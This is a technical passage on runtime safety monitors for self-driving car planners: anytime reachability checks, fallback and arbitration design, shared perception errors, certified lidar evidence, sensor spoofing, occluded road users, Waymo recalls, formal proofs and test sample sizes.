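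### Starting with a coarse answer

Gruber and Althoff instead use an anytime algorithm, which produces a usable answer quickly and improves it until time runs out. The early answers are too cautious, so stopping early can make the monitor reject a safe plan but not accept an unsafe one.

The algorithm uses three models of each road user, ordered from cheapest to most expensive to compute. The simplest assumes that the road user can move in any direction at any speed up to a maximum. The next limits its acceleration, and the last also makes it follow the lanes. For each road user and each tenth of a second in the horizon, the software does the following:

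1. It takes the occupancy it predicted for that moment in the previous cycle, which is still valid but larger than necessary. Only the newest tenth of a second has no earlier prediction.
2. It checks whether this occupancy overlaps the ego vehicle's.
3. If they overlap, it computes the occupancy with the simplest model, keeps only the area that both predictions allow, and checks again.
4. If they still overlap, it moves on to the next model.
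5. Once it has verified the plan, it uses any remaining time to shrink the occupancies for the next cycle.

Suppose the simplest model allows speeds of up to 30 m/s. After one second, the front car's rear bumper could be as little as 10 metres ahead of the ego vehicle's starting position, while an ego vehicle holding 20 m/s will have travelled 20 metres. Under this model, a collision is therefore possible. If acceleration is limited to 8 m/s², the rear bumper is at least 51 metres ahead of the starting position, so the plan passes for that moment. For a car 150 metres away, the simplest model is enough for the next couple of seconds.

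In a left turn at a junction with three other vehicles, the algorithm took 12 milliseconds and was about eight times as fast as checking everything with all three models. Two of the vehicles needed only the simplest model, and the third needed all three. In a motorway lane change with two other vehicles, the algorithm took 3 milliseconds and was about 47 times as fast. Both tests ran in MATLAB on one thread of a laptop processor, with a time horizon of 1.7 seconds.

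Neither test had the crowded traffic that motivated the method. At the junction's average of 4 milliseconds per vehicle, 100 road users would take 0.4 seconds, though many might be far enough away to need only the simplest model. The method also saves less time when a road user breaks an assumption, because the software has to discard its earlier predictions for them. Worst-case timing tests should include such violations.

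### Reachability within a fixed time

A monitor can also refine the ego vehicle's reachable set within a time limit. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), using a one-tenth-scale racing car with a Jetson TX2, a small NVIDIA computer for robots. The software took the controller's current command, assumed the car would keep following it for one second, and enclosed the car's possible positions in a series of boxes. It then repeatedly halved the time step and recalculated the boxes, which made them fit more tightly. Before each repetition, it estimated how long the calculation would take and stopped if there was not enough time left.

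They allowed either 10 or 25 milliseconds per check and ran 20 checks a second. Each row summarises 30 one-minute runs on the Jetson.

| Speed | Time allowed | Average time | Slowest check (average over runs) | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 10 ms | 5.1 ms | 10.9 ms | 0.58% |
| 0.5 m/s | 25 ms | 10.4 ms | 24.4 ms | 0% |
| 1.0 m/s | 10 ms | 5.6 ms | 14.4 ms | 1.61% |
| 1.0 m/s | 25 ms | 9.4 ms | 31.6 ms | 0.03% |

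A miss rate of 1.61% means one late check about every three seconds, even though the average check used just over half the time allowed. Some checks were late because the software always finished any refinement it started, to keep the result sound. The computer also ran ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee timing. Musau and colleagues assumed that other cars would keep their speed and direction, so their method needs to account for a wider range of behaviour from those cars before it can protect against sudden braking.

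### Late plans and late verdicts

A monitor that waits for plans needs to notice when they stop coming. Moller and colleagues add a time safeguard for this purpose. The supervisor records when it last received a valid trajectory and issues a negative verdict if the gap exceeds a set limit:

t − t_received > T_max

The supervisor does not need to determine whether the planner crashed, ran out of time or produced something invalid. Moller and colleagues cite 0.1 seconds as a safety benchmark for a self-driving car's response time and 0.7 to 1.5 seconds as the range for human drivers. In their test, the supervisor logged warnings when it detected artificial gaps between recorded trajectories, but the prototype had no fallback to start.

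A missing verdict counts as a rejection, so the car continues with its stored motion. It does not have to brake at once. If the stored motion includes another 0.3 seconds of normal driving, a verdict that arrives 0.1 seconds late does no harm.

A late acceptance is more dangerous than a late rejection. Suppose the acceptance arrives 0.2 seconds after the car has passed the point where the plan begins. At 20 m/s the car is 4 metres further on and may already be braking, so the check no longer covers its situation. The car should discard any acceptance that arrives after the plan's starting time.

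Engineers can also prepare for a planner that runs out of time. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) suggests reusing the remaining part of the previous solution, or computing a stopping manoeuvre on a separate controller while the main planner works. A separate controller adds cost, but a slow main planner cannot delay it.

### What to do after a rejection

The quickest response is to carry out the stored fallback, which the monitor has already checked, but this interrupts the drive. *AutoAgent0* tested a driving model on unusual simulated situations, such as animals crossing and blocked roads. Checking the model's plans, with braking as the only alternative, cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route. However, the share of successful routes fell from 63.4% to 60.0%, because a car that can only brake cannot drive around an obstacle.

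If the planner has already produced several candidate plans, trying the next one takes little time. At 10 milliseconds per check, a monitor could check ten in a tenth of a second. But if the planner has failed to detect a pedestrian, all ten may pass through the pedestrian's position.

Software can also repair the rejected plan by keeping its usable beginning and changing the rest, as in the 2024 method for trajectories that break traffic rules. Repair disturbs the drive least, but it takes time, and the monitor has to check the repaired plan before the car can use it.

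A second planner is more likely to propose something different. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner et al., 2026) combines a rule-based planner with a mainly learned one and applies the same check to both. In 1,118 simulated scenarios from nuPlan, the rule-based planner's proposal failed the check in 0.45% of time steps and the learned planner's in 0.37%. The car made an emergency stop only when both failed, which happened in 0.12% of time steps.

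If the two planners failed independently, they would fail together in 0.0017% of steps, about 70 times less often than they did, so they evidently tend to fail in the same situations. When each planner drove alone with the same check, the learned one triggered emergency braking in 0.31% of steps and the rule-based one in 0.14%. Adding a second planner therefore reduced emergency braking much more for the learned planner than for the rule-based one.

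*AutoAgent0* uses a vision-language model to choose a recovery manoeuvre, such as creeping forward, driving around an obstacle or reversing. If the check rejects the manoeuvre, the model receives the reasons and tries another. With the same improved obstacle detection in both cases, the success rate rose from 74.0% with braking alone to 83.4% with this method. Collisions also rose, from 0.050 to 0.145 per route, because the car moved more. Choosing manoeuvres at random caused more collisions and slightly fewer successes than braking alone, so a larger choice of manoeuvres does not by itself raise the success rate.

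These recovery decisions take seconds, which is far too slow to avoid an imminent collision. They make more sense after the stored fallback has stopped the car and it needs a way past the obstacle.

### Arbitration graphs

An arbitration graph arranges these responses in a fixed structure. Researchers first used such graphs for football-playing robots. Each behaviour, such as following a lane or changing to the left lane, has conditions for starting and for continuing. An arbitrator ranks the behaviours that are currently allowed, for example by priority or cost.

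Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, add a safety check to the arbitrator. It asks the highest-ranked behaviour for a trajectory and checks it. If the trajectory fails, the arbitrator asks the next behaviour, and so on. In their driving example, every behaviour has to supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its planned one, and the check compares the fail-safe trajectory with the worst-case occupancies of other road users. Below the normal behaviours are three fallback layers:

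- continue the last planned trajectory, in case the problem is brief
- drive the stored fail-safe trajectory
- make an emergency stop

In the two-car example, suppose the ego vehicle has driven the first second of Plan B while the front car has been braking fully. The ego vehicle is still doing 20 m/s and has 34.1 metres in which to stop. A simplified graph could offer these options:

| Option, in order | Distance needed | Result |
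|---|---|---|
| Hold 20 m/s for half a second, then brake at 6 m/s² | 43.3 m | Rejected |
| Slow at 4 m/s² for half a second, then brake at 6 m/s² | 36.5 m | Rejected |
| Stored fallback: brake at 6 m/s² now | 33.3 m | Accepted |
| Emergency stop at 8 m/s² | 25.0 m | Not needed |

If the front car had braked less and left 40 metres, the second option would have passed and the ego vehicle could have slowed more gently.

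Spieker and colleagues tested the design in a simulated lane change. They deliberately made the condition for changing lanes too optimistic, so the ego vehicle pulled out in front of a fast car at 1.9 seconds and the two collided at 5.3 seconds. With the check on, the arbitrator rejected the lane change and selected lane following instead, and the ego vehicle slowed until the other car had passed. The test shows how the mechanism works, but one hand-made scenario is little evidence of how often it would succeed.

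The design has a timing problem if the arbitrator computes each option only after rejecting the previous one. With 99 milliseconds to plan each option and 10 to check it, three options take about a third of a second. Engineers can compute the options in parallel, or set a time after which the arbitrator goes straight to the stored fallback.

The emergency stop is exempt from the check because the car needs something to do when every other option fails. Spieker and colleagues therefore want it to be simple and to work without information about the surroundings. In Mosaic, which is also an arbitration graph, the emergency stop is straight-line braking at 8 m/s². Halfway through a swerve, this might leave the car across two lanes. Zheng and colleagues note that tools can generate switching logic that is guaranteed to select the correct fallback after a fault. It is still difficult to show that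 this guarantee holds for a real car in a high-speed emergency stop.

The system also has to rule out a plan that fails a check. In one of the AutoAgent0 tests, an RSS monitor called for braking as animals crossed the road, but the system kept the original plan because it had a higher overall score, and the car hit them. The comparison was set up so that the system could use a replacement only if it outscored the original plan, so the collision is stronger evidence against that rule than against RSS.

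### Switching and switching back

If the planner's proposals alternate between barely safe and slightly unsafe, the car may brake and accelerate repeatedly. To prevent this, Musau and colleagues' system switches to the backup controller at the first unsafe command but switches back only after 30 consecutive safe ones, which takes 1.5 seconds.

That delay suits a backup that can drive normally. If the fallback is to brake at 8 m/s², 1.5 seconds of braking slows a car from 20 to 8 m/s (72 to 29 km/h), possibly because of a single false alarm. A car with a hard-braking fallback should be able to return to the planner as soon as a new plan passes, as long as that plan has its own fallback. The planner can then be limited to gentle acceleration for the next few seconds to avoid jerky driving.

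Requiring several warnings before intervening is a riskier way to filter out brief false alarms than letting the car continue its approved driving until the fallback begins. At the end of the approved driving, the car can still stop. One monitor in the AutoAgent0 comparison measured the driving model's uncertainty and slowed the car only after three consecutive warnings. In one scene there were fewer than three in a row, and the car hit a pedestrian.

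Before returning control, the car also has to send the planner its current position and speed. After 0.3 seconds of braking at 8 m/s², a car that was travelling at 20 m/s has slowed to 17.6 m/s. A plan that still starts at 20 m/s has the wrong initial state, and the monitor should reject it.

### The harm an intervention can do

Suppose a driver follows the ego vehicle at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 metres, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s². If a false alarm makes the ego vehicle brake at 8 m/s² to a stop, the driver behind needs 63.3 metres to stop but has only 55, and hits the ego vehicle at 10 m/s (36 km/h).

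Either of two changes would prevent this crash. The monitor could accept a new plan after half a second, when the ego vehicle has slowed only to 16 m/s and the driver behind has plenty of room. Alternatively, the fallback could start earlier and brake at 4.6 m/s², which would leave about 10 metres between the cars when both have stopped, but the ego vehicle would then brake more often.

In one case tested by Musau and colleagues, intervening apparently made collisions more likely. In simulation, their safety system eliminated collisions for one controller and reduced them for the others in most settings. But when a controller that steers towards the largest gap drove at 0.5 m/s with two other cars on the track, there were no collisions in ten runs without the safety system and collisions in all ten with it. The paper does not explain this result, but the backup controller drove at no more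 than 0.3 m/s while the other cars drove at 0.5 m/s, so they may have hit it from behind.

Recent papers report how often their systems intervene, though only in simulation:

| System | Interventions | Collisions without the check | Collisions with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Emergency braking in 0.12% of time steps | 40 in 1,118 scenarios | 16 in 1,118 scenarios |
| AutoAgent0, braking only | 54.2 per km | 0.445 per route | 0.050 per route |
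| AutoAgent0, with recovery planning | 20.3 per km | 0.445 per route | 0.145 per route |

Mosaic's rate amounts to 197 steps of emergency braking in about 4.6 hours of driving. Even if those steps came in runs of ten, Mosaic would have intervened about four times an hour, while the sample requirement allows one unnecessary intervention in 100 hours. AutoAgent0 intervened once every 49 metres even with recovery planning. In a separate set of tests, it raised the same driving model's success rate from 48.8% to 63.6% but lowered its comfort score from 93.4 to 76.0.

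Researchers selected the scenarios that both systems drove in, and many were difficult, so the systems probably intervened more often than they would in ordinary traffic. Some interventions prevented crashes, but neither paper reports how many were unnecessary.

Le Large and colleagues count only collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault, which would normally exclude being hit from behind. The simulated drivers in their test also respond to the car ahead, so they may avoid crashes that a distracted person would not. To measure the harm false alarms cause, a test would need to count every collision and include following drivers who react late.

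## Finding what the monitor misses

The monitor checks each plan against a list of detected objects and a set of rules. It can apply the rules correctly and still accept a dangerous plan if a car is missing from the list or the rules don't cover a hazard. Its code can also contain mistakes.

### When the planner and the monitor share an error

The monitor rejects Plan B (1.5 seconds at 20 m/s, then braking) because the front car could stop in the way. Suppose the perception software fails to detect that car. The planner and the monitor both get the same list, which shows an empty lane, and the planner proposes to drive on. Until the car appears on the list, the monitor accepts Plan B and every other plan that stays in the lane.

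A safety calculation that ignores errors shared by the planner and the monitor can greatly underestimate the risk. Suppose one plan in 100,000 is unsafe and the monitor misses 1% of unsafe plans, whatever caused them. Then one plan in 10 million is both unsafe and accepted. But if a tenth of the unsafe plans come from perception errors that the monitor shares, it misses all of those and 1% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is then 10.9%, and about one plan in 920,000 is both unsafe and accepted.

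Chow and colleagues argue that perception, rather than control, is the weakest part of the safety argument for a self-driving car. Engineers use machine learning to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Without that description, they have no specification to verify the software against.

Giving the monitor its own perception software helps if the two systems make different mistakes. However, two networks trained on similar recordings might both fail to recognise an overturned lorry. Using different sensors would probably make the systems more independent than adding a second network that uses the same camera.

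### Making the planner supply the evidence

The lidar monitor that Chow and colleagues tested using confetti to simulate snow is part of a broader design called Certified Control. In this design, the main driving software must support each proposed action with a certificate containing signed sensor readings and, where needed, an interpretation of them.

Lidar works well for checking whether the lane ahead is clear because each reading is physical evidence about the pulse's path. If a laser pulse comes back from a point 60 metres away, nothing solid blocked its path to that point. The monitor checks that the selected points lie beyond the stopping distance, span the lane and leave no horizontal gap above a set width.

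The main software can therefore cause a false alarm by choosing badly, but it can't hide an obstacle wider than the permitted gap. In one test, the researchers made the snow filter wrongly discard readings from plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The missing points left a gap in the certificate, so the monitor rejected the certificate. The lidar monitor had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the software that prepared its certificates.

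The permitted gap between readings determines what the monitor can miss. One setting excludes obstacles at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, so it can rule out a car but not a motorcycle. The same angle between readings corresponds to about 23 centimetres at 25 metres, the distance in which the ego vehicle can stop from 20 m/s. A finer setting requires more points and takes longer to check. At the tested setting, a certificate was about 3 kilobytes and took tens of milliseconds to check.

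Some obstacles cause errors at any monitor setting. A paper bag and a rock of the same size leave the same hole in the lidar data, so the monitor may brake for the bag. A thin horizontal bar, such as a car park barrier, can fall between two rows of laser beams, so that the lidar misses it completely.

The lidar certificate also does not account for the front car's motion. At 20 m/s, the ego vehicle needs 35 metres to stop if it begins braking after half a second. A monitor that required 35 metres of empty lane would reject ordinary following at 30 metres, even though the front car needs room to stop too. To accept that gap, the monitor would need trustworthy evidence of the front car's speed and a limit on how hard it can brake.

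Lane markings are harder to certify because they are a social convention rather than a physical obstacle. Chow and colleagues' monitor checks that the proposed lane lines are parallel and the right distance apart, then checks that they match bright lines or edges in a signed camera image. It caught several errors in recordings from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, but it also rejected correct lines where the paint had faded or other cars covered it. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, too slow for the 0.1-second deadline in the sample requirement.

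A stripe of sunlight on a concrete barrier could pass both checks. The researchers therefore added lidar points to show that the lines lay on the ground, and the monitor then rejected a lane line made of tape on a raised platform. This version still depends on the main software's estimate of where the ground is, so some of the perception system must still be trusted.

Certified Control also requires driving software that produces this kind of evidence for its actions, so it can't be used with an end-to-end network that outputs only a trajectory and no certificate.

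### Sensor spoofing

In a spoofing attack, someone feeds a sensor false signals, for example by firing laser pulses at a lidar unit. Signatures stop an attacker who has taken over the main driving computer from inventing readings, but they don't help against spoofing, because the sensor measures the false signal and signs the result. Chow and colleagues therefore include the sensors among the parts engineers must trust.

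The easier attack is probably to make the car detect an obstacle that isn't there. The monitor then rejects safe plans and the car brakes, perhaps in front of a driver who is following too closely.

Hiding a real obstacle from a lidar certificate is harder. Erasing the readings from the car in front would leave a gap, and the monitor would reject the certificate, so the attacker has to replace them with readings that seem to come from farther away. At the setting above, the permitted gap at 30 metres is about 28 centimetres. To hide a car 1.8 metres wide, the attacker therefore needs at least six false readings in every row of laser beams that crosses it. This requirement does not guarantee that the attack will fail.

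An attacker could also replay genuine readings from when the road was clear. The signature therefore has to cover the time of measurement, and the monitor has to reject old data. At 20 m/s, a reading that is one second old overstates the distance to a stationary obstacle by 20 metres.

Comparing lidar with radar and cameras forces an attacker to fool several sensors consistently. Engineers have to decide what the monitor does when the sensors disagree about whether a space is occupied. If it treats the space as occupied, the attacker can still make the car brake by fooling any one sensor.

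### Road users hidden from view

Even perfect sensors cannot see through a building or a parked lorry. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* deals with this by assuming that a vehicle may be waiting just out of sight. The method has four steps:

1. Find where the edge of the visible area crosses mapped lanes.
2. Discard crossings that can't matter, such as those on lanes that never meet the ego vehicle's route.
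3. Place an imaginary vehicle at each remaining crossing. It can be anywhere along that edge, point in any direction within a set range, and travel at any speed from zero to 110% of the speed limit.
4. Compute everywhere this vehicle could go and check the plan against that area, as for a detected vehicle.

In a simulated T-junction based on a real one, a container hides traffic on the main road until the ego vehicle is about 2 metres from joining it. If the ego vehicle accounts only for visible traffic, it approaches at 9 m/s, detects another vehicle after 2.1 seconds and has to brake as hard as it can. They collide if the other driver doesn't react in time and either is going 10% too fast or the road is wet. If the ego vehicle also accounts for an imaginary hidden vehicle, it slows down in advance and stops to give way. If the road turns out to be empty, it can join after slowing to about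 2.4 m/s.

The method discards lanes without right of way, so it does not allow for a hidden driver who ignores a stop sign. It also places its imaginary vehicles on mapped lanes, so a child behind a parked van requires a separate assumption about the child's position on the pavement and maximum running speed. The simulations assumed perfect perception. If the sensors wrongly report that an area is visible and empty, the method has no visibility boundary there at which to place a hidden vehicle.

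In the ego vehicle's lane, engineers can require the fallback to end within the stretch of road visible to the sensors. The simulated sensors had a range of 50 metres. A car that drives on for half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s² can stop within that distance from at most 24.6 m/s (88 km/h). If a bend cuts the view to 30 metres, the limit drops to 18.3 m/s (66 km/h).

A monitor can reduce unnecessary slowing by storing recent observations. In another simulation, a passing vehicle blocked the view of a lane that had been partly visible moments before, and the ego vehicle slowed as though the lane had never been visible. If the nearest 40 metres of the lane were empty one second ago and no vehicle there exceeds 15.4 m/s, any hidden vehicle must still be at least 24.6 metres away. The monitor can therefore safely shrink the area where a hidden vehicle might be.

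### Hazards missing from the rules

Software sometimes responds incorrectly to hazards in plain view. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo robotaxis that failed to do so. According to the opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), media reports prompted the investigation.

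NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation for its December 2025 recall of 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's driving software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. In August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while children might still have been crossing.

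Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September and finished installing a fix eight weeks later, on 17 November. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

The incidents continued. The National Transportation Safety Board is examining cases in Austin, Texas, including two from January 2026. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which is an investigation into whether a recall worked, and wrote that most of the reported incidents had happened after the correction. The query covers 2,895 vehicles (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

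This does not show that the correction made things worse. The original fault lasted about two months, but nearly a year passed between the correction and the query, so the later, longer period could include more incidents even at a lower rate. The later cases may also have other causes, which NHTSA is trying to identify.

Road closures led to more recalls. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which its cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed motorway lanes. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo updated the software in June and resumed motorway driving.

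By November, California had barred Waymo's robotaxis from its motorways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles reported that three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame and a fourth had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo then suspended motorway driving nationwide.

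Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, one for closed motorway lanes and the other for junctions where people direct traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the number of vehicles as 4,488 and describes cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still working on a fix for it.

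Waymo does not mention its onboard validation layer in the school-bus or construction-zone report, so it is unknown whether the layer checked for these hazards or what verdicts it gave.

A monitor that checks only for collisions would accept a plan to pass a stopped school bus if the road were clear. To catch such plans, a monitor needs a rule for each hazard and the information to apply it. The table lists some possible rules, including one for the hazard described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In that May 2026 recall, Waymo reported that cars on faster roads might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane.

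| Hazard | Possible rule | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus | Stay stopped until the lights are off and the arm is in | State of the lights and stop arm |
| Closed lane or ramp | Do not cross a line of cones or pass a closure sign | Cones and signs, or a current list of closures |
| Flooded lane | Stop before water that may be too deep | Extent and depth of the water |
| Police directing traffic | Follow the officer's signals over the traffic lights | Who is directing traffic, and what each gesture means |

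These rules would help most where the car has detected the hazard but prioritised something else, as with the school buses. They would not help where the car has failed to recognise the hazard, as in Phoenix, unless the monitor gets its information from another source, such as a list of planned closures. Waymo's June remedy included operational changes to better identify planned construction zones.

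Rules can also conflict. If a lorry has stopped in the ego vehicle's lane and cones close the next one, swerving across the cones may be the only way to avoid a crash. A monitor that always forbids crossing cones would block that swerve. Engineers could allow it only when no braking manoeuvre passes the monitor's checks, but they would then be writing the same kind of priorities that went wrong in the main software.

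The school-bus case also weakens the argument that engineers can freely rewrite a planner because the monitor will check its output. A change to the prediction software exposed a problem in existing features. The monitor protects only against the hazards it checks for, so a major change to the driving software is a reason to look for missing rules again.

### Proving the monitor's own code correct

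Even with complete rules, a programming mistake can make the monitor accept unsafe plans. Plan B's fallback must end before the front car's rear bumper, which could come to rest 54.1 metres ahead. If a programmer used the front car's centre instead, the monitor would set the limit at 56.6 metres and could accept a plan that ends in a collision.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, built a monitor with a proof that rules out mistakes of this kind, all the way down to the machine code. The monitor checks whether a robot can follow a path to its next waypoint and arrive within a permitted range of speeds. They built it in three stages:

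1. They wrote a mathematical model that combines the controller's choices with the equations of the vehicle's motion.
2. They proved in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, that any choice that passes certain conditions keeps the vehicle safe for an unlimited number of control cycles.
3. Another tool, VeriPhy, turned those conditions into a program and proved that the machine code enforces them, including when the processor rounds numbers.

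On a straight road, the main condition for not arriving too fast is:

vT + ½aT² + ((v + aT)² − v_max²)/(2B) + ε ≤ d

Here v is the current speed, a is the proposed acceleration and T is the longest time until the next check. B is the available braking, v_max is the highest speed allowed at the waypoint, ε is the position tolerance and d is the distance to the waypoint. The first two terms give the distance covered before the next check, and the third gives the distance needed to slow down afterwards.

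Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and must slow to 10 m/s by the waypoint. With checks every 0.1 seconds, braking of 8 m/s² and a tolerance of 1 metre, it may keep its speed until the next check only if the waypoint is at least 2 + 18.75 + 1 = 21.75 metres away.

Bohrer and colleagues also proved liveness, meaning that the vehicle can still reach its waypoint if it makes suitable choices. This proof rules out a monitor that is safe only because it never lets the vehicle move. The liveness proof took 589 manual steps and the safety proof took 279, with software filling in the rest. Engineers can reuse both proofs for other vehicles of the same type by changing the numbers.

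The guarantee assumes perfect sensing, safe waypoints and a vehicle that moves as the model predicts, within the tolerance. Safe waypoints are the most important assumption for a plan monitor. If the planner places a waypoint 60 metres ahead and the front car stops at 54.1 metres, this monitor can approve driving into it. The monitor verifies only that the car will follow the plan, so something else has to verify that the plan avoids other road users.

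The third assumption, that the vehicle moves as the model predicts, often failed in simulation. A second part of the monitor checks this assumption. With the best-performing controller, the check failed 4% of the time in tight turns, 8% on a rectangular course and 66% on wide, fast curves. Each failure triggered braking, but without the full guarantee. No safety violations occurred, so the monitor was useful in practice, but the proof did not apply for most of the drive on the fast course.

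*Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) describes two more problems. The monitor uses only the waypoint's position relative to the vehicle, so it doesn't account for the edges of the road. It can also trigger the fallback for small deviations that pose no immediate danger.

One solution adds a forward reachability check, which tests whether the vehicle could hit an obstacle or leave the road within a short time. If the proved condition fails but the reachability check passes, the main controller keeps control and the software stores a state to return to. The fallback takes over only if the reachability check also fails. This reduces needless interventions, but the vehicle drives for a while without the long-term guarantee, and the check assumes that the vehicle model is accurate.

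Proving that a monitor's code meets its specification does not show that the specification contains the right rules. If the specification omits school buses, for example, even a verified monitor will not account for them.

### Where to get unsafe plans

Testers need many unsafe plans to measure how often a monitor misses them, and ordinary driving provides few. They can alter recorded trajectories to cause collisions, as in the tests of FORCE-OPT, or use a formula to construct cases whose right answer is known. But real planners may fail in ways that neither method produces.

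*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han et al., 2026) searches for such failures in Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. It combines situations that the planner handles separately, such as following a lane or turning at traffic lights, with different movements of other vehicles. After each simulation, it scores how close the car came to failing. It keeps the scenarios that came closest, changes the other vehicles' movements slightly and runs them again.

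Kim and colleagues found 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests. Not all of these are suitable for testing a plan monitor, because the count includes cars that got stuck or failed to complete the trip. A monitor would be right to accept a plan to stay at a standstill, even though the plan may be useless. Testers first have to pick out the cases with an unsafe plan and save each plan as it was before the danger became obvious.

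Testers should also introduce faults on purpose. Deleting the car ahead from the object list tests what happens when perception misses it. Testers can also delay the list by 0.3 seconds, shorten a lorry by 2 metres or remove a row of cones. Road incidents can supply more tests, and every recall described above could become a set of tests with different speeds, road layouts and weather.

It makes sense to run each case twice, first with a correct list of objects and then with the output of the real perception software. If the monitor rejects Plan B in the first run and accepts it in the second, the fault is in perception. If it accepts Plan B in both, the fault is in the monitor's rules, assumptions or code.

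### Testing the monitor in a moving simulation

Running the monitor on stored plans one by one is quick and gives clear rates of misses and false alarms, but it doesn't show what happens after the monitor accepts or rejects a plan. In a closed-loop simulation, the car acts on each decision, other road users respond, and the planner proposes its next plan from the new situation. Only closed-loop testing can show whether a rejection comes early enough, whether the fallback works, and whether a run of false alarms leads to a rear-end collision.

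Closed-loop results can also hide misses. A monitor might accept an unsafe plan and then reject the next one in time, so the simulation ends without a collision. Testers should record every verdict as well as the outcome of the drive. They should also run each scenario without the monitor, because a drive that is safe with or without the monitor is no evidence that it helped.

Misses and false alarms need separate figures, because a combined accuracy figure hides the misses when unsafe plans are rare. Dividing the misses further by hazard and cause also helps, since a monitor may catch nearly all plans with unsafe following distances but almost none that conflict with hand signals.

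### How many tests are enough

The sample requirement asks for at least 300 unsafe cases to support a miss rate below 1%. To support a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, testers need so many independent cases that a monitor with a miss rate of 0.1% would have at most a 5% chance of catching them all:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

That means about 3,000 unsafe cases without a single miss. If there are misses, the number rises:

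| Misses in the test | Cases needed for a rate below 1% | Cases needed for a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

Testers should set the number of cases in advance. If they keep adding cases until the result looks good, the 95% figure no longer holds. After engineers correct a miss, testers need new cases, because the correction may work only on the examples the engineers knew about.

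Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Kim and colleagues grouped their 520 hazardous behaviours into 156 distinct cases and then into 15 root causes. If a monitor caught all 520 behaviours and they were independent of each other, its miss rate would be below 0.6% with 95% confidence. With 156 independent cases, the limit would be 1.9%, and with 15 it would be 18%. The right limit depends on how differently the monitor treats cases with the same cause, but it could be much closer to 18% than to 0.6%.

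The result also applies only to the mix of cases tested. If 30 of the 3,000 cases involve a car cutting in at night, catching all 30 shows only that the miss rate for that hazard is below about 10%. To have the same confidence for each hazard, testers need about 3,000 cases of each.

False alarms require a separate test in ordinary traffic. The sample requirement allows one unnecessary braking event per 100 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 hours with no such event, assuming the events occur independently. Engineers can collect these hours with a human driver at the wheel while the monitor records its verdicts but cannot brake. The driver's choices will differ from the planner's, so the engineers should repeat part of the test with the planner in control.

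### What regulators ask for

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems. They require manufacturers to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe. Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles in service and report safety problems to the authorities.

In-service monitoring means collecting and analysing records from vehicles on the road, as Waymo did when it noticed more robotaxis passing school buses. It can reveal a missing rule, but only after cars have encountered the hazard. Unlike a run-time monitor, it does not stop a plan that a car is about to carry out.

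The UN rules set requirements for the driving system as a whole and leave its internal design to the manufacturer, so they do not require a separate plan monitor. But a manufacturer that relies on one in its safety case must support its claims about the monitor with evidence. This would reasonably include the monitor's behaviour set, its miss rate for each hazard and the perception errors it shares with the planner.

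Two industry standards are relevant to that evidence. ISO 26262, the standard for component faults, lets engineers divide a demanding safety requirement between two parts of a system, such as a planner and its monitor, only if the parts are sufficiently independent. Independence is hard to argue if both parts use the same object list. UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles, calls for measurements that show whether a safety case's claims still hold once the vehicles are in use. For the monitor in the two-car example, one such measurement would be how often cars in front brake harder than 8 m/s².
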